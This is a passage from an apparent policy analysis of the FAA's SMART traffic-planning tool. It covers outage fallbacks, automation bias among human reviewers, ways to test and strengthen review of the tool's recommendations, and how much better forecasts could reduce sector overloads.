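In both countries, the authorities protected safety by letting fewer aircraft fly, which delayed passengers. An outage of SMART in the fall of 2026 would have caused much less disruption, because managers could have gone back to TFMS. Once TFMS is gone and staff use SMART for hundreds of flights a day, an outage may force the FAA to cut traffic too. The FAA should know in advance how many flights managers can handle without the tool.

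The British software was designed to stop when it could not process a flight plan. A planning tool that keeps running on incomplete data may be worse for safety than one that shuts down, because nobody would know to reduce traffic.

Both cases also show that a second copy is a poor backup if it has the same fault. Despite its age, TFMS is a better fallback for SMART than a second copy of SMART would be.

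November's ground stop was more serious for controllers because it affected radar and radio. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when it began, and all landed safely because some frequencies and radar feeds kept working. Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that a contractor trying to fix a network problem had accidentally caused the stop, according to Chappell (2026) in *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*. The contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, while the maker of one device said it had worked as the installer configured it, according to Hanson (2026) in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. Both American failures began during repair work. The FAA could lower that risk for SMART by testing each update on stored traffic data before installing it.

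### Why reviewers can miss bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency of people to rely too much on a machine's recommendation. It can lead to errors of commission, in which someone follows bad advice, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. A manager might make an error of omission in the 22-aircraft example.

The lawmakers' letter cites *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. They found that people monitor automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention. The problem affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it. They also concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that teams are prone to it as well as individuals. These findings raise doubts about the FAA's main safeguard,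 which is a series of expert reviewers.

According to the letter, people over-rely on automation "particularly under overworked conditions". The 2010 review supports this for monitoring, but later studies of time pressure are less consistent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which examines automation bias among pathologists, notes that earlier studies had conflicting results and that the effect may depend on the task. It also cites a 2005 study in which less experienced doctors were more likely to change a diagnosis that differed from the software's. New traffic managers may therefore need more protection than experienced ones.

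The more recent experiments come from outside traffic management. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public. Participants identified an aircraft with the help of a guide, received a recommendation that sometimes contradicted their answer, and could then change that answer. They switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9 to 9.0 percent of cases, depending on the group.

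Those rates are low, but participants had formed their own view before they saw the advice. A traffic manager usually sees SMART's proposal first, which makes it easier to accept the proposal without working out an alternative. The experiment measured only errors of commission, not how often people miss a problem that the software fails to flag.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favorably. If a manager can accept a reroute with one click but has to write a paragraph to refuse it, managers will refuse fewer reroutes and will accept some that they should have refused.

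There is also evidence that automation bias is weaker among professionals doing their normal work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Many of the studies that found bias paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. There was much weaker evidence of bias among experts doing realistic work.

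Traffic managers are experts with a strong stake in the result, so they should do better than the online workers. But according to the survey, predicting the future is harder than judging what is already visible and may increase the bias. SMART's advice is all about the future. The research suggests that managers will catch many but not all bad recommendations, and it gives no reliable estimate of the share they would miss.

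### Making the review count

Adding reviewers helps only if they can see different things. Suppose four people check each recommendation and each catches 80 percent of the errors. If their mistakes are independent, only one error in 625 gets past all four. But if half of the errors come from data that all four share and cannot check, slightly more than half of all errors get through, and a fifth reviewer would hardly change that.

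Local managers can get some information independently of SMART by looking at live radar and TFMS, talking to the controllers and asking who is available for the next shift. The FAA could make better use of this by having managers first estimate how many aircraft a sector can handle, and only then showing them SMART's figure. That would slow them down, so it makes more sense for reroutes that add several flights to a busy sector than for a shortcut through empty airspace.

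Reviewers also need enough time to use that information. A manager who has two minutes to review a proposal can check for an obvious mistake but probably cannot work through the effects on three neighboring sectors. If several reroutes arrive together during a storm, it may be safest to leave some unused. SMART could help by automatically discarding recommendations that nobody reviews in time.

The tool can help managers see how uncertain a forecast is. If the display shows only "16 aircraft expected," a manager has no reason to worry about a threshold of 18. Adding "with a 19 percent chance of more than 18" gives the manager a reason and takes only a few more seconds to read. The display should also show the age of the weather and traffic data. The percentages have to be accurate, because managers will be too confident if the sector exceeds that threshold on 40 percent of the days when SMART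 gives a 19 percent chance.

Managers must also be free to refuse the tool's recommendations without defending every decision to their bosses. If they fear retaliation of the kind a whistleblower alleged at Potomac TRACON, formal permission to refuse is worth little. The FAA should therefore avoid setting facilities a target for high acceptance rates.

A better measure is how often reviewers catch advice known to be bad. Airport security tests its X-ray screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into pictures of real bags. The FAA could mix faulty recommendations with good ones in a simulator, including some based on data with flights missing and others that would overload a neighboring sector. The test should also include overloads that SMART doesn't warn about, because managers who judge advice well may still miss those. A few hundred trials would measure the quality of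 the review better than any count of acceptances.

### How the tool could make flying safer

Human planners also make mistakes, and controllers already deal with unexpected overloads. SMART doesn't have to be perfect, but it does have to be safer than TFMS and the current methods. Officials say it can spot potential overloads before they occur, according to FLYING. If it does this well, controllers should face fewer overloads like the one with 22 aircraft.

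The benefit depends on how much the forecasts improve. The next table again uses a threshold of 18 and assumes that forecast errors follow a bell curve. The first row has about the same uncertainty as the earlier example of 32 flights.

| Aircraft planned for the sector | Standard deviation of the error | Chance of more than 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.8 aircraft | 19% |
| 16 | 2 aircraft | 11% |
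| 16 | 1.5 aircraft | 5% |
| 17 | 1.5 aircraft | 16% |

If SMART cuts the typical error from 2.8 aircraft to 1.5 and the FAA keeps planning for 16, overloads become about a quarter as common. That reduction is a strong argument for better forecasting and could outweigh the harm from an occasional bad recommendation. Lawmakers who want a pause should count the overloads SMART might have prevented as a harm of pausing, although that harm was small in October.

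The last row shows how the FAA could lose most of this benefit. If it uses the better forecasts to plan for one more aircraft, the chance of an overload rises to 16 percent, only slightly below what it was before the forecasts improved. This is a realistic possibility, because Bedford wants controllers to handle more traffic. It may even be a sensible choice, since airlines and passengers gain from the extra flight and overloads are still a little rarer. But the FAA would then have used most of the improvement to add capacity, and could not also claim a large gain in safety.

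The FAA could measure the tool's effect from data it already needs for its alerts. For each sector, it would record how many minutes per day the actual number of aircraft exceeded the threshold, and how many flights crossed the sector that day. It could include these figures in a trial that switches the tool on and off at random. The thresholds have to stay the same during the trial, because raising one from 18 to 20 would remove some overloads from the figures without making the controller's job easier.
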